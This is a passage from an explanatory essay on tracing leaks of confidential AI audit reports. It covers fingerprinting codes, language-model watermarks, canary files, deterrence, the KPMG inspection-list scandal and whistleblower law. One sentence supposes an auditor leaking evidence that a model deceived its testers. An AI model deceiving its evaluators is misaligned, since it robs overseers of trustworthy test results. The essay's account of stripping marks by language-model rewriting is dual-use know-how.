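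Auditors who know about the marks also have a reason to protect their copies and not lend them to colleagues. Alberta's law requires recipients to report a lost voter list immediately, according to Elections Alberta's *Alleged Inappropriate Distribution of List of Electors* (2026). An auditor whose laptop disappears would have a personal reason to report the loss immediately, because a thief might publish a copy with that auditor's pattern.

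## Tracing leaks that have been rewritten or merged from several copies

A canary trap works best when the leaked text comes from a single copy and keeps that copy's wording. Several recipients can make it less effective by combining their copies, or one can do so by rewriting the text.

### How two recipients can frame a third

Collusion means that two or more recipients compare or merge their copies to hide the source of a leak. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a marked copy of a report. A word processor's comparison tool can show them every place where their wording differs. The variation points where they happen to have the same version look like ordinary text.

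Theories of collusion usually start from the marking assumption that colluders can alter only the points where their copies differ. Where their copies agree, the leaked copy keeps the shared version. The example below has four recipients and four variation points.

| Recipient | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
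| Dev | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ana and Ben can see that their copies differ at points 2 and 3. They can choose either version at each point, which gives four possible merged copies. Two of these match Ana's and Ben's own copies, 0001 matches nobody's, and 0111 matches Carla's. If Ana and Ben toss a coin at each point, the leaked copy has a 1 in 4 chance of matching Carla's exactly, even if they have never heard of her. An investigator who looked only for an exact match would then accuse Carla and clear Ana and Ben.

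Longer patterns make this accident very unlikely. The report in the previous section had 40 recipients and random patterns of 60 points. Ana and Ben's copies agree at about 30 points and differ at about 30. At each point where they differ, the merged copy matches one of them. If they divide these points evenly, the merged copy matches each of them at about 45 points, and if they divide them unevenly, it matches one of them at more than 45. An innocent recipient matches at about 30 points and has a 1 in 15,000 chance of matching at 45 or more.

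Investigators should therefore count how many points match instead of requiring all of them to. With 110 points, they could accuse anyone whose copy matches the leak at 77 or more. This would catch at least one of two colluders about 99% of the time, with less than a 0.1% chance of accusing any innocent person. At two points per page, the report would need to be about 55 pages long.

Counting matches can't identify the colluders if a third person joins and, wherever their copies differ, they always choose the version that only one of them has. Three random copies all agree at about 15 of 60 points, and at the other 45, one copy differs from the other two. Each colluder therefore matches the leaked copy at the 15 shared points and at about 15 of the others. An innocent recipient also matches at 30 points on average, so adding more points of the same kind does not help.

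### From pay television to fingerprinting codes

Cryptographers first studied a slightly different problem. In *Tracing Traitors*, Chor, Fiat and Naor (1994) designed schemes to find the source of a leak when many parties have access to sensitive data. A later version of the same title gives the example of pay television, where a broadcaster encrypts its programmes and sells each customer the keys to decrypt them. Investigators who find a pirate decoder can use the keys inside it to identify the customer who supplied them.

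This method protects keys but not the content people see after using them. A customer can record a film and distribute the recording without leaking a key, just as an auditor can copy out a paragraph without leaking one.

Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, put the marks into the data itself, such as a document, software or a film. They assigned each recipient a codeword from a fingerprinting code, which is designed so that investigators can trace a leaked copy even if several recipients have combined theirs. Each digit of a codeword occupies one position, which in a report is one variation point.

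Their codes, from the 1990s, were long. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) gives the length as proportional to c⁴ log n, where c is the number of colluders and n the number of recipients, so doubling the number of colluders made the code 16 times as long. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced the length to the order of c² ln(n/ε), where ε is the highest acceptable probability of accusing an innocent recipient. He also proved that no code could be shorter than this by more than a constant factor.

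### How the Tardos code works

In the random patterns above, each version of a phrase went to about half the recipients. Tardos's main idea was to make some versions rare. How rare they are varies from point to point, and the recipients do not know by how much. The procedure's five steps follow Laarhoven and de Weger's *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011).

1. The company decides how many colluders it wants to guard against and what false accusation rate it will accept. From these it calculates the number of positions, 100c² ln(n/ε).
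2. For each position, a computer draws a secret bias p, a number between 0 and 1. It draws values near 0 and 1 more often than values in the middle, with a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). It excludes the most extreme values, those within 1/(300c) of either end.
3. At each position, the computer gives each recipient version 1 with probability p and version 0 otherwise. If p is 0.1, about 4 of 40 recipients get version 1.
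4. After a leak, investigators score every recipient at each position where the leaked copy has version 1. A recipient who also has version 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points. A recipient who has version 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)) points. Positions where the leaked copy has version 0 do not count.
5. The investigators add up each recipient's points and accuse anyone whose total exceeds 20c ln(n/ε).

If the chance p of receiving version 1 is 0.1 and the leaked copy has version 1, a recipient with version 1 gains 3 points, and one with the other version loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient has a 10% chance of gaining 3 points and a 90% chance of losing a third of a point, so their average change is zero. If p is 0.9, a match on version 1 is weak evidence because nearly everybody has it, so it adds only a third of a point.

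The biases defeat the three colluders' trick of choosing the version that only one of them has. That version is often rare among the 40 recipients, so its owner gains a lot of points. The colluders cannot reliably avoid this, because three copies are too few to show which versions are rare.

The c² in the formula comes from comparing the colluders' scores with chance. Whatever the colluders do, their combined score grows in proportion to the number of positions, ℓ, so their average score grows in proportion to ℓ/c. An innocent person's score varies by chance, typically by no more than about √ℓ. To separate the two, ℓ/c must be several times larger than √ℓ, so ℓ must be several times larger than c². The logarithm appears because each of the n recipients must have less than an ε/n chance of reaching the threshold by luck.

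For 40 recipients, two colluders and a false accusation rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 100 × 4 × ln(40,000), or about 4,200 positions. Tardos rounded the logarithm up to a whole number, which raises the total to 4,400. A report with two variation points per page would need over 2,000 pages, and guarding against four colluders would make it four times as long.

### Shorter codes

Later researchers kept the c² and reduced the constant of 100. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, replaced Tardos's arbitrary choices with adjustable parameters and found that the code could be about four times shorter. Part of the reduction came from setting the probability of missing the colluders separately from the probability of accusing someone innocent. A company might well accept more misses, since failing to find a leaker is usually less unjust than blaming the wrong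 person.

In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues reached a length about five times shorter than the original. They also allowed more misses and assumed that the total scores roughly follow a normal distribution (bell curve). In other work, Škorić and colleagues changed the scoring so that positions where the leaked copy has version 0 also count. Laarhoven and de Weger combined this scoring with Blayer and Tassa's method of proof, without needing to assume a normal distribution.

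The table applies the proven constants to the same 40 recipients, two colluders and 0.1% false accusation rate, without rounding the logarithm.

| Result | Constant | Positions needed | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos | 100 | 4,239 | The chance of missing both colluders is at most about 2% |
| Blayer and Tassa | 85 | 3,603 | The chance of missing both is at most 1 in 40,000 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | 23.79 | 1,009 | The same |
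| Laarhoven and de Weger, with more misses | 10.89 | 462 | The chance of missing both may be as high as 70% |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, for large groups | 4.93 | Does not apply | The number of colluders is very large |

The smallest constants hold only for large groups, so they don't help a company worried about two or three auditors. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) cites a constant of about 5.35, also only for large groups, for a version that draws its biases from a short list of values. Better scoring methods lower the constant to 2, the best possible, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes*.

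All these lengths are sufficient for a proof, but a shorter code may work in practice. Laarhoven and de Weger note that their proof uses several loose bounds, so a code that fails its conditions might still be secure. The match count for Ana and Ben needed only 110 positions because it dealt with exactly two colluders. A company that relied on it would take the risk that a third auditor might join them.

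The marking assumption is a bigger problem for written reports than the length. It is fairly reasonable for a film, where a studio can hide a mark across many frames and a pirate who cannot find it cannot remove it without spoiling the picture, but anyone can change a sentence in a report. Once Ana and Ben notice a few pairs such as "for example" and "for instance", they know what kind of mark the company uses and can change every similar phrase, including those where their copies agree.

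### Versions written by a language model

A company could get far more positions by having a language model write the variations. If each of 30 pages has 20 sentences and the model writes two versions of every sentence, the report has 600 positions instead of 60. That is enough for the 462-position code in the table but not for the 1,009-position one. Somebody would have to check 600 pairs of sentences instead of 60 short phrases.

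*Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2024) describes a way to automate the writing. Two language models rewrite text in subtly different styles. The system uses the first model to hide a 0 in a sentence and the second to hide a 1. A third model learns to tell the two styles apart and reads the digits back. This "multi-bit" watermark can carry a recipient's number, whereas a "zero-bit" watermark shows only that a text is marked. All three models were versions of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

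Other methods hide the number in the choice of individual words. *SAEMark* (2025) summarises several of them, including a 2024 system by Qu and colleagues that divides a user's number into segments. Before the language model writes each word or word fragment, the system picks one segment using a rule that looks random, and uses that segment's value to select a "green list" of words. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a word from the list. No single word reveals the number, so a detector tries each possible value for a segment and checks which value's lists contain more of the text's words than chance would explain.

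This method suits text that a model writes from scratch. If a company used it to rewrite an audit report, a secret rule would influence the wording of every sentence, including those that describe risks. A stronger influence makes the mark easier to read but pushes the model further from the wording it would otherwise choose. The method is probably safest in background material, such as a description of how an evaluation team organised its work.

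A leaker can also use a language model to reword a report, replacing most of the wording in a few minutes. Some marks may survive by luck, and whether they help identify the leaker depends on how many there were originally. Suppose that rewriting scrambles 80% of the marks. With 600 marked positions, the leaker's pattern would match at about 360. An innocent recipient's would match at about 300, with less than a one in a million chance of reaching 360. With 60 positions, the leaker's pattern would match at about 36, and about three of the 39 innocent recipients would match at least that many.

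The 20% is only an assumption, and the calculation also depends on the leaker publishing the whole rewritten report. A one-page summary would leave out most of the sentences, along with their marks.

### Canary files that AI services can recognise

*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several kinds of hidden mark survive. It uses steganography, which hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, to put identifiers in documents called "canary files" and detect when someone submits one to an AI service. The service, or a filter on an organisation's own network, checks the submitted text for known identifiers before the model reads it, and can block the request and alert the owner if it finds one.

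This could help with accidental leaks by auditors, many of whom use AI tools to search long transcripts. Raz and colleagues recall that Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT in 2023, and the company then banned such tools. An auditor who did the same with a developer's unreleased test results might not think of it as disclosure.

Three of their four marks can be added to an existing document without visibly changing it. The first replaces ordinary spaces with other characters that look like spaces, the second inserts zero-width characters between letters, and the third replaces some Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, such as "а".

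The fourth mark requires a newly invented document. The system treats the identifier as a number between 0 and 1. The language model GPT-2 assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system divides the range from 0 to 1 into slices, giving each word a slice in proportion to its probability. It writes the word whose slice contains the number, then divides that slice in the same way to choose the next word. Someone with the same model and settings can replay these steps to recover the number. Each word or word fragment carries about 2.5 to 5 bits, so the system can hide a long identifier in a short document.

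The researchers marked 100 documents with each method, then altered the texts and tried to recover the identifiers. The existing documents were Wikipedia extracts of about 3,000 characters, roughly a page, and the invented ones were shorter.

| Change to the text | Unusual spaces | Zero-width characters | Cyrillic letters | Invented text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
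| Collapsing all spaces into ordinary ones | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Removing invisible formatting characters | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing lookalike letters back to Latin | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Removing everything except basic English characters | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Removing punctuation and capital letters | 100% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

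Each method fails in different circumstances, so combining them helps, though not always. The researchers cleaned up invented text with zero-width characters and Cyrillic letters by removing the zero-width characters, restoring lookalike letters and deleting all other unusual characters. The identifier was still readable in 97% of cases. When they added unusual spaces to the same combination, recovery fell to 0% because the clean-up deleted those spaces and ran words together, so the decoder could no longer read the text.

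No combination survived rewriting by a language model, which Raz and colleagues call the hard limit of their system. The identifier was either fully readable or completely lost in each file, so there was none of the partial evidence that the 600-position calculation relies on. They argue that rewriting takes the leaker time and may garble passwords or code. Garbling matters to a thief looking for passwords, but a leaker who wants to reveal that a model deceived its testers loses little if the wording changes.

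False alarms do not seem to be a serious worry. The researchers ran their four decoders on 100 unmarked documents, checking identifiers in two ways, and found no false match in 800 trials. In one of the two schemes, the identifier is a 128-bit value computed with a secret key. Even with ten million identifiers on file, a random value has about a 3 in 10³² chance of matching one. Such low odds also protect innocent recipients from Carla's problem. If Ana and Ben mixed characters from two such files, the resulting value would almost certainly belong to nobody. But investigators would have no reason to suspect Ana or Ben either, whereas a Tardos code could still point to one of them.

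Raz and colleagues also tested the system against ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files for payment. Their ransomware used a language model to decide which of 288 files were valuable, and two of those files were canaries. Without the filter, the ransomware finished the attack in 177 seconds. In two runs with the filter, each using a different combination of marks, it detected a canary after 63 and 113 seconds and blocked all further requests before the ransomware had encrypted anything. The researchers ran both the model and the filter themselves in this test.

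In an audit, the AI service would have to cooperate. OpenAI could look for its own canary files in ChatGPT, but if an auditor pasted one into a competitor's product, OpenAI would need the competitor to check for it and report back. An auditing firm could put the filter on its own network, which would catch mistakes made on office computers. Neither check would detect an auditor who ran a model on a personal laptop, and that model could also rewrite the file and remove the marks. A cooperating online service would detect the file, though, if a leaker uploaded it for rewriting.

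The marks have practical drawbacks for auditors as well. An auditor who searched a report for "pathogen" would miss every place where one of its letters was Cyrillic. The mark made from spaces uses the first 72 spaces in the file, so a paragraph quoted from page 10 would not contain it. A company would have to keep the invented documents out of the evidence. It could put one in an archive under a name such as "old passwords", where nobody would need to open it for the audit.

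### When only the substance appears

A journalist who receives a marked report may describe its contents without using any of its wording. For example, the journalist might write that an unreleased model helped novices with a biological task and that the company's staff disagreed about what to do. A longer code or a better watermark would not help trace this leak, because the published text contains nothing that the company varied between copies.

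Investigators can sometimes recover the marks from a page that a reporter sends the company to ask whether it is genuine, as The Intercept did with Reality Winner's document, or from a scan the reporter posts later. Many articles also include a quotation, because readers trust quotations more than summaries. If every sentence in the report has two versions, one quoted sentence would cut the number of suspects from 40 to about 20, provided the reporter copied it exactly and only one copy was involved.

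Otherwise, investigators have to work from the facts in the story. If only five people knew one of them, the company can start with those five, whatever words the reporter used. A mistake can be even more revealing. If an early draft gave the wrong date for a test, and the company corrected it before most recipients saw the report, an article with the wrong date probably came from someone who read the draft. The company must not plant mistakes, but it can record those that occur naturally and who received each draft.

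Colluders can mislead investigators with facts as well as wording. In the earlier example of 12 auditors, two biologists read the biological test notes and three security specialists read the reports of unrepaired flaws. Suppose the company also lets the two lead auditors read everything, and an article then reveals one fact from each set. Only the leads had access to both, so anyone who assumes a single source will suspect them. But a biologist and a security specialist could each have given the reporter one fact, perhaps without knowing about the other, and both leads would then be innocent, like Carla.

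## Punishment, proof and deterrence

Finding out who leaked a report can't make its contents secret again, but it may discourage other people from leaking. The effect depends on what they expect to gain and lose by leaking.

In the simplest model, p is the probability that the company will identify and punish a leaker, S is what the punishment would cost that person, and G is the person's expected gain. The threat deters the leak if:

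p × S > G

The economist Gary Becker published a more general version in 1968, which a later collection reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). In his model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility, meaning how much the person values the possible outcomes on average, is higher than that of doing something else. If the offence brings in Y and the punishment costs f, its expected utility is:

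p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone who values every dollar equally, this comes to Y − pf, which gives the simple model above.

### An example with identical and marked copies

Suppose 50 auditors hold a confidential report and one of them could gain $50,000 by passing it to a rival company. Punishment would cost this auditor $400,000, mostly in lost future income. The criminologist Daniel Nagin points out in *Deterrence* that the certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities, one for each stage between the offence and the penalty. The figures below are only illustrative.

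| Stage | Identical copies | Marked copies |
|---|---|---|
| The company learns of the leak | 60% | 60% |
| It traces the leak to the right person | 10% | 80% |
| It proves its case and imposes the penalty | 75% | 75% |
| All three happen | 4.5% | 36% |
| Expected penalty | $18,000 | $144,000 |

With identical copies, the expected penalty is well below the $50,000 gain, so it would not deter this auditor. The company would have to raise the penalty above $1.1 million to do that. With marked copies, a penalty of about $139,000 would be enough.

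The marks help much less if the rival keeps the report to itself. If that lowers the company's chance of discovering the leak from 60% to 10%, the expected penalty with marked copies falls to $24,000, and leaking becomes profitable again. An auditor could also avoid the marks by describing the report over the phone. Marked copies work best when a newspaper prints the text, so a company worried about rivals cannot rely on them.

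### Whether research on crime applies to auditors

Becker showed that because catching offenders is expensive, it can be cheaper to catch few of them and punish those few severely. This approach may tempt an AI company, because writing a huge penalty into a contract costs much less than marking copies and keeping logs. But most auditors could not pay a $1 million penalty, and they may not take the threat seriously if they think the company will never catch them.

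Evidence about ordinary crime suggests that catching more offenders deters crime better than punishing them more harshly. Nagin (2013), in an earlier review also called *Deterrence*, found that studies of police presence consistently showed a deterrent effect, while lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest one. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises another of his reviews, states that even very harsh punishment deters poorly when criminals think they are unlikely to be caught.

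The later *Deterrence* discusses several of the better studies. In Florida, offenders face much harsher punishment once they turn 18, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. Another study found that young men who reached the age of adult criminal responsibility raised their estimate of the chance of being jailed for car theft by about 5 percentage points on average, but it found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. California's "three strikes" law did seem to deter some crime, as people who risked 25 years or more in prison for a third serious conviction had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group. A randomised trial also found that the threat of an imminent, short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. Nagin concludes that a penalty must be harsh enough to matter, but that making a severe penalty even more severe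 adds little deterrence.

These studies concern street crime and unpaid fines, so they provide little direct evidence about auditors. Becker's model implies that people who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment, while cautious people respond more to a larger punishment. If auditors are more cautious than car thieves, severity may matter more to them.

Nagin's explanation of why the certainty of getting caught matters suggests that it should matter for auditors too. He argues that getting caught has informal consequences, such as losing friends' approval, a job or a reputation, which can be far worse than the official penalty. AI auditors work in a small field and depend on the trust of a few companies. Suppose that $300,000 of the auditor's $400,000 loss comes from a ruined reputation and $100,000 from damages. Doubling the damages would raise the expected penalty by only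 25%, while doubling the chance of identification would double it. It therefore seems sensible for a company to spend more on finding leakers than on threatening them, although nobody has tested this on AI auditors.

### People the threat does not reach

Larger penalties do little to prevent accidental leaks, because an auditor who emails the wrong attachment gains nothing and did not choose to leak. They may encourage some people to check the address twice, but they can also make an accident worse. An auditor who expects to lose their job over a missing laptop has a reason to spend a day looking for it before telling anyone. The company would do better to forgive honest mistakes that are reported promptly and punish people who hide them.

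People who leak out of conviction may accept the penalty. Edward Snowden publicly identified himself as the source of the NSA documents within days of their publication, so a better chance of tracing him would have deterred him very little. An auditor who believes that a company is about to release a catastrophic model may likewise think that protecting many lives matters more than keeping a career. The law protects some disclosures of this kind, and higher penalties alone might discourage those as well. A trusted way to raise the concern with a regulator would give such a person an alternative to the press.

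Some auditors leak results only in private conversation. An auditor who tells a spouse about a surprising test result gains almost nothing but sees almost no chance of punishment. Some Supreme Court employees apparently did not think of such conversations as leaks, and auditors may not either. Training can change that belief more easily than the threat of punishment can.

### Why a match is not proof

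The model includes only punishment of the right person, so a company needs to know how far it can trust its tracing method. Suppose one of 100 recipients has leaked a report, and a test flags the leaker 90% of the time and each innocent recipient 1% of the time. On average, it will flag 0.9 leakers and 0.99 of the 99 innocent recipients. The probability that a flagged person is guilty is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99), or about 48%. A manager who knew only that the test flags 1% of innocent people might wrongly think a flagged person was 99% likely to be guilty.

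If investigators test all 100 copies and the test flags exactly one person, the probability that this person is guilty rises to 90%. If it flags two, the probability for each is about 47%. Investigators should therefore test every copy before they accuse anyone. They can also make the test stricter, which would reduce false accusations but miss more leakers. If the test flagged the leaker only 70% of the time and each innocent recipient 0.1% of the time, a flagged person would be guilty about 88% of the time.

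Even a correct match identifies only the copy that leaked, not the person who leaked it. A hacker may have stolen the file, or the recipient may have forwarded it to a colleague who then leaked it. Forwarding the file may break the recipient's agreement, but it is a different offence from sending it to a rival. If there is a 20% chance that someone other than the recipient leaked the matching copy, the 48% falls to 38% and the 90% falls to 72%.

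To raise the 38% to 95%, investigators would need further evidence that is about 31 times as likely if the recipient leaked the report as if they did not. Starting from 72%, the evidence would need to be about seven times as likely. It must not depend on the match. A second mark in the same file does not help rule out theft, because anyone who stole the file would have taken both marks. Better evidence would be a message from the recipient to the rival, or a record that the recipient exported the leaked pages shortly before they appeared. Investigators also need to check the recipient's computer for signs of an intruder, account for any they find, and let the recipient see the evidence and respond.

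Harsher penalties should require stronger proof. A match between a leak and an auditor's marked copy may justify suspending that person's access for a week while investigators check, because the company can restore it and apologise if the auditor is cleared. It does not justify telling others in a small profession that the person is a leaker. Auditors who fear being wrongly named may refuse marked copies, or refuse to work with the company at all.

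### The available sanctions

A company can end an auditor's access within minutes, without going to court. Losing access hurts auditors who need it for their work, and it prevents a second leak from the same source. But the company can use the same power against a critic who has leaked nothing. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", according to The Indian Express. A fair agreement would require the company to give its reasons and let somebody independent review a permanent exclusion.

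Suing for breach of contract takes longer. The company has to prove that the auditor broke the agreement and how much money the company lost as a result. The loss is difficult to prove if the auditor revealed a score that the company was about to publish. A contract can set the damages in advance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish the auditor rather than reasonably estimate the loss. Even if the company wins, the auditor may not have the money to pay.

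Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can also sue a rival that obtained a secret knowing that someone had leaked it. A court can order the rival to stop using the secret and, if it acted wilfully and maliciously, award extra damages of up to twice the ordinary amount. This makes rivals less willing to buy the secret, which reduces what a leaker can gain. The company must show that the information was valuable because it was secret and that it took reasonable steps to protect it. Access limits and logs help to show that it took those steps. The law is poorly suited to protecting a dangerous biological procedure that has no commercial value.

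Professional discipline works well only where people need a licence or official permission to practise. An accountant who leaks can lose both, but AI auditing has no general licensing system. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting AI auditors and creating a body that oversees them and can revoke their accreditation. This body could investigate an accusation independently of the company that made it. It could also stop an auditor who leaked one company's secrets from moving to another, which the first company cannot do alone.

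A company might also try to keep auditors from working for its rivals. The Indian Express reports that in October 2026, AI companies and evaluators were discussing a rule that nobody embedded at one company could work at another at the same time. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit roles. These rules apply to honest auditors too, so they are better understood as prevention than punishment. They also reduce the supply of experts. California, where many of the companies and auditors are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor after leaving a job.

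### The KPMG leak

Between May 2015 and early 2017, senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained and used confidential plans for inspections of the firm's audits. The plans belonged to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that inspects the work of financial auditors. The PCAOB keeps secret which audits it will inspect so that firms cannot improve the paperwork beforehand. In this case, the regulator corresponds to an AI auditor, and KPMG to an AI company that learns which tests to expect.

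KPMG badly wanted better inspection results. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined in its 2013 inspections, according to *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order whose facts KPMG admitted. In 2015, KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it. On his last day at the regulator, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of planned inspections, to a personal hard drive. He testified that David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

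Sweet then helped to recruit a friend from the PCAOB, Cynthia Holder. In March 2016, another PCAOB inspector, Jeffrey Wada, telephoned her and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients on that year's list. He was angry about recently missing a promotion. The following January, he sent her his CV and asked for help getting a job at KPMG, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud*).

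KPMG had already issued its reports on the 13 clients, but its staff still had time to edit the supporting papers. They reviewed the papers for seven banks and told colleagues the work was routine. KPMG's inspection results improved so much that Thomas Whittle, one of the partners involved, worried about how to explain a decline if the leaks stopped. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks' audits and found deficiencies in six.

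In February 2017, Wada passed on a list of 47 audits by phone. The leak came to light because the people using the list had to tell others about it. Sweet warned a KPMG partner that one of her audits was on it, and the partner became suspicious and told her supervisor. KPMG's management then reported the matter to the PCAOB. Marks on the documents would not have revealed Wada's call. Stricter access limits might have prevented it, because the PCAOB had by then assigned him to a different accounting firm and he may not have needed KPMG's list.

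KPMG agreed in June 2019 to pay $50 million to settle charges over its use of leaked PCAOB data. The settlement also covered widespread cheating on the firm's internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), so the sum does not show how large the penalty for the leak alone would have been.

The criminal cases failed. In March 2019, a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the United States. Middendorf received a sentence of a year and a day in prison and Wada nine months, according to *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. The wire fraud charges depended on treating the inspection lists as property. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled in an unrelated case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that advance information about a planned government regulation was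 not the government's property. Prosecutors then conceded that they had not proved that the PCAOB's information was property either. On 5 December 2023, the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023).

Courts also overturned the convictions of those who had pleaded guilty. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that a judge cleared Holder in March 2024, after she had served eight months in prison, and that the courts had thrown out the convictions of Sweet, Whittle and a third partner, David Britt.

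Someone who leaks an AI company's secrets could still be prosecuted despite these rulings. In 1987, the US Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential business information was property under the fraud laws, and an unpublished training method seems closer to that than to a regulator's schedule. A leak of a government institute's test plans might be harder to prosecute as fraud.

Some professional penalties did not depend on a criminal conviction. The SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021) barred Whittle from practising before the agency as an accountant because of his professional conduct. By contrast, the SEC had suspended Wada and Middendorf in January 2020 because they were convicted felons, according to Going Concern's *SEC Takes Away Privileges From Another Felon in KPMG PCAOB Scandal*. An AI company could write its agreement to follow the Whittle approach, so that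 loss of access depends on the company's own proven findings rather than on whether prosecutors win a case.

### Punishing the person or the organisation

A penalty on one person leaves their colleagues free to ignore the problem. If an auditing firm could lose all its work with a company, its managers have a reason to check who opens sensitive files, and its staff have a reason to report a careless colleague. Managers and staff can also see things the company cannot, such as a file on a personal laptop. After the scandal, KPMG cut the time staff had to edit audit papers after a report from 45 days to two business days.

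The same penalty gives a firm a reason to hide a leak. Suppose an auditing firm discovers that an employee has leaked a report. It would lose $10 million if the company found out, and it thinks there is a 30% chance of that. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of $3 million, so a firm that cared only about money would report the leak only if reporting cost less. A company can encourage reports by promising a much smaller penalty for firms that come forward quickly. The SEC took KPMG's own reports and cooperation into account when it accepted the settlement.

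Managers who stay silent may need their own penalty. Scott Marcello, KPMG's vice chair of audit, learned in early 2016 that his staff had obtained confidential PCAOB information but failed to act properly. The scheme continued for about another year. The PCAOB (2022) fined him $100,000, at the time its largest penalty on an individual in a settled case. Marcello neither admitted nor denied the findings.

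Collective penalties also fall on people who did nothing wrong. A large consulting firm could survive losing one client, but a nonprofit with a few dozen staff might have to close, and the public would lose its future audits. Knowing this, its employees might be even less willing to report a leak than KPMG's were. For a small auditor, it would usually be better to exclude the leaker and any manager who hid the leak, and let everyone else continue under closer supervision.

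## Whistleblowing and other disclosures that rules must permit

A penalty that deters an auditor from selling test results to a rival can also deter one from reporting a crime to a regulator. Whistleblowers may even be easier to deter, because they usually receive no payment to offset the penalty. The expected penalty of $144,000 in the earlier example would deter an auditor who hoped to sell a report, but it could also deter a whistleblower who was only fairly sure that the company was hiding a danger.

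An auditor might break an NDA for private gain, which would harm the company, or to give a warning that might prevent an accident. A confidential report to a regulator also exposes far less than a post on social media, which could spread instructions for an attack along with the warning. Disclosure rules therefore need to depend on who receives the material and why, as well as whether the company agreed.

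### Whom the law protects

Four sets of rules matter most for AI audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of the largest AI developers. A US federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives immunity from trade secret claims to people who report suspected violations of law. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to obstruct reports to that agency. Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to violations of the Act.

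| Rule | What a person may report | To whom | Does it cover an outside auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | No, only the developer's own employees who work on serious safety risks |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | A suspected violation of any law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal | Yes, as an individual |
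| SEC Rule 21F-17 | A possible violation of securities law | The SEC | Yes, as an individual |
| EU directive and AI Act | A breach of the AI Act or of other listed EU laws | The organisation itself, a public authority and, under some conditions, the public | Usually, if the auditor learned of the breach through work |

Of the three American rules, only SB 53 covers a danger even if nobody has broken a law. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But a METR researcher working inside OpenAI is METR's employee, so SB 53 would not stop OpenAI from ending that researcher's access after a report to the attorney general.

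The trade secret immunity covers auditors, but it has gaps. It blocks claims under trade secret law but does not mention breach of contract, for which an AI company could also sue. American courts often refuse to enforce contracts that conceal crimes, but an auditor cannot be certain beforehand that a court will do so. The immunity protects "an individual", so an auditing organisation may not qualify. Companies must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. A company that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the federal trade secrets law.

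Rule 21F-17 applies to contracts, including those with people who are not employees. In January 2024, the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from contacting the agency. An auditor could rely on the rule if, for example, a company told investors that its safeguards worked when it knew they did not. However, an auditor who loses access cannot sue under the rule, which the SEC enforces.

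An outside auditor in California who finds that a model is dangerous but breaks no law has little protection, because SB 53 excludes outside auditors and the two federal rules require a suspected violation. The EU's rules are broader. The whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and contractors' staff, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a violation. However, a California court might not apply the directive to an audit in San Francisco.

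### Disclosures that a court or regulator compels

A court can order an auditor to produce documents, and an NDA is not grounds for refusing. The auditor should normally tell the company at once, so that the company can ask the judge to limit who sees the material. American judges can seal trade secrets or allow only the opposing side's lawyers to read them.

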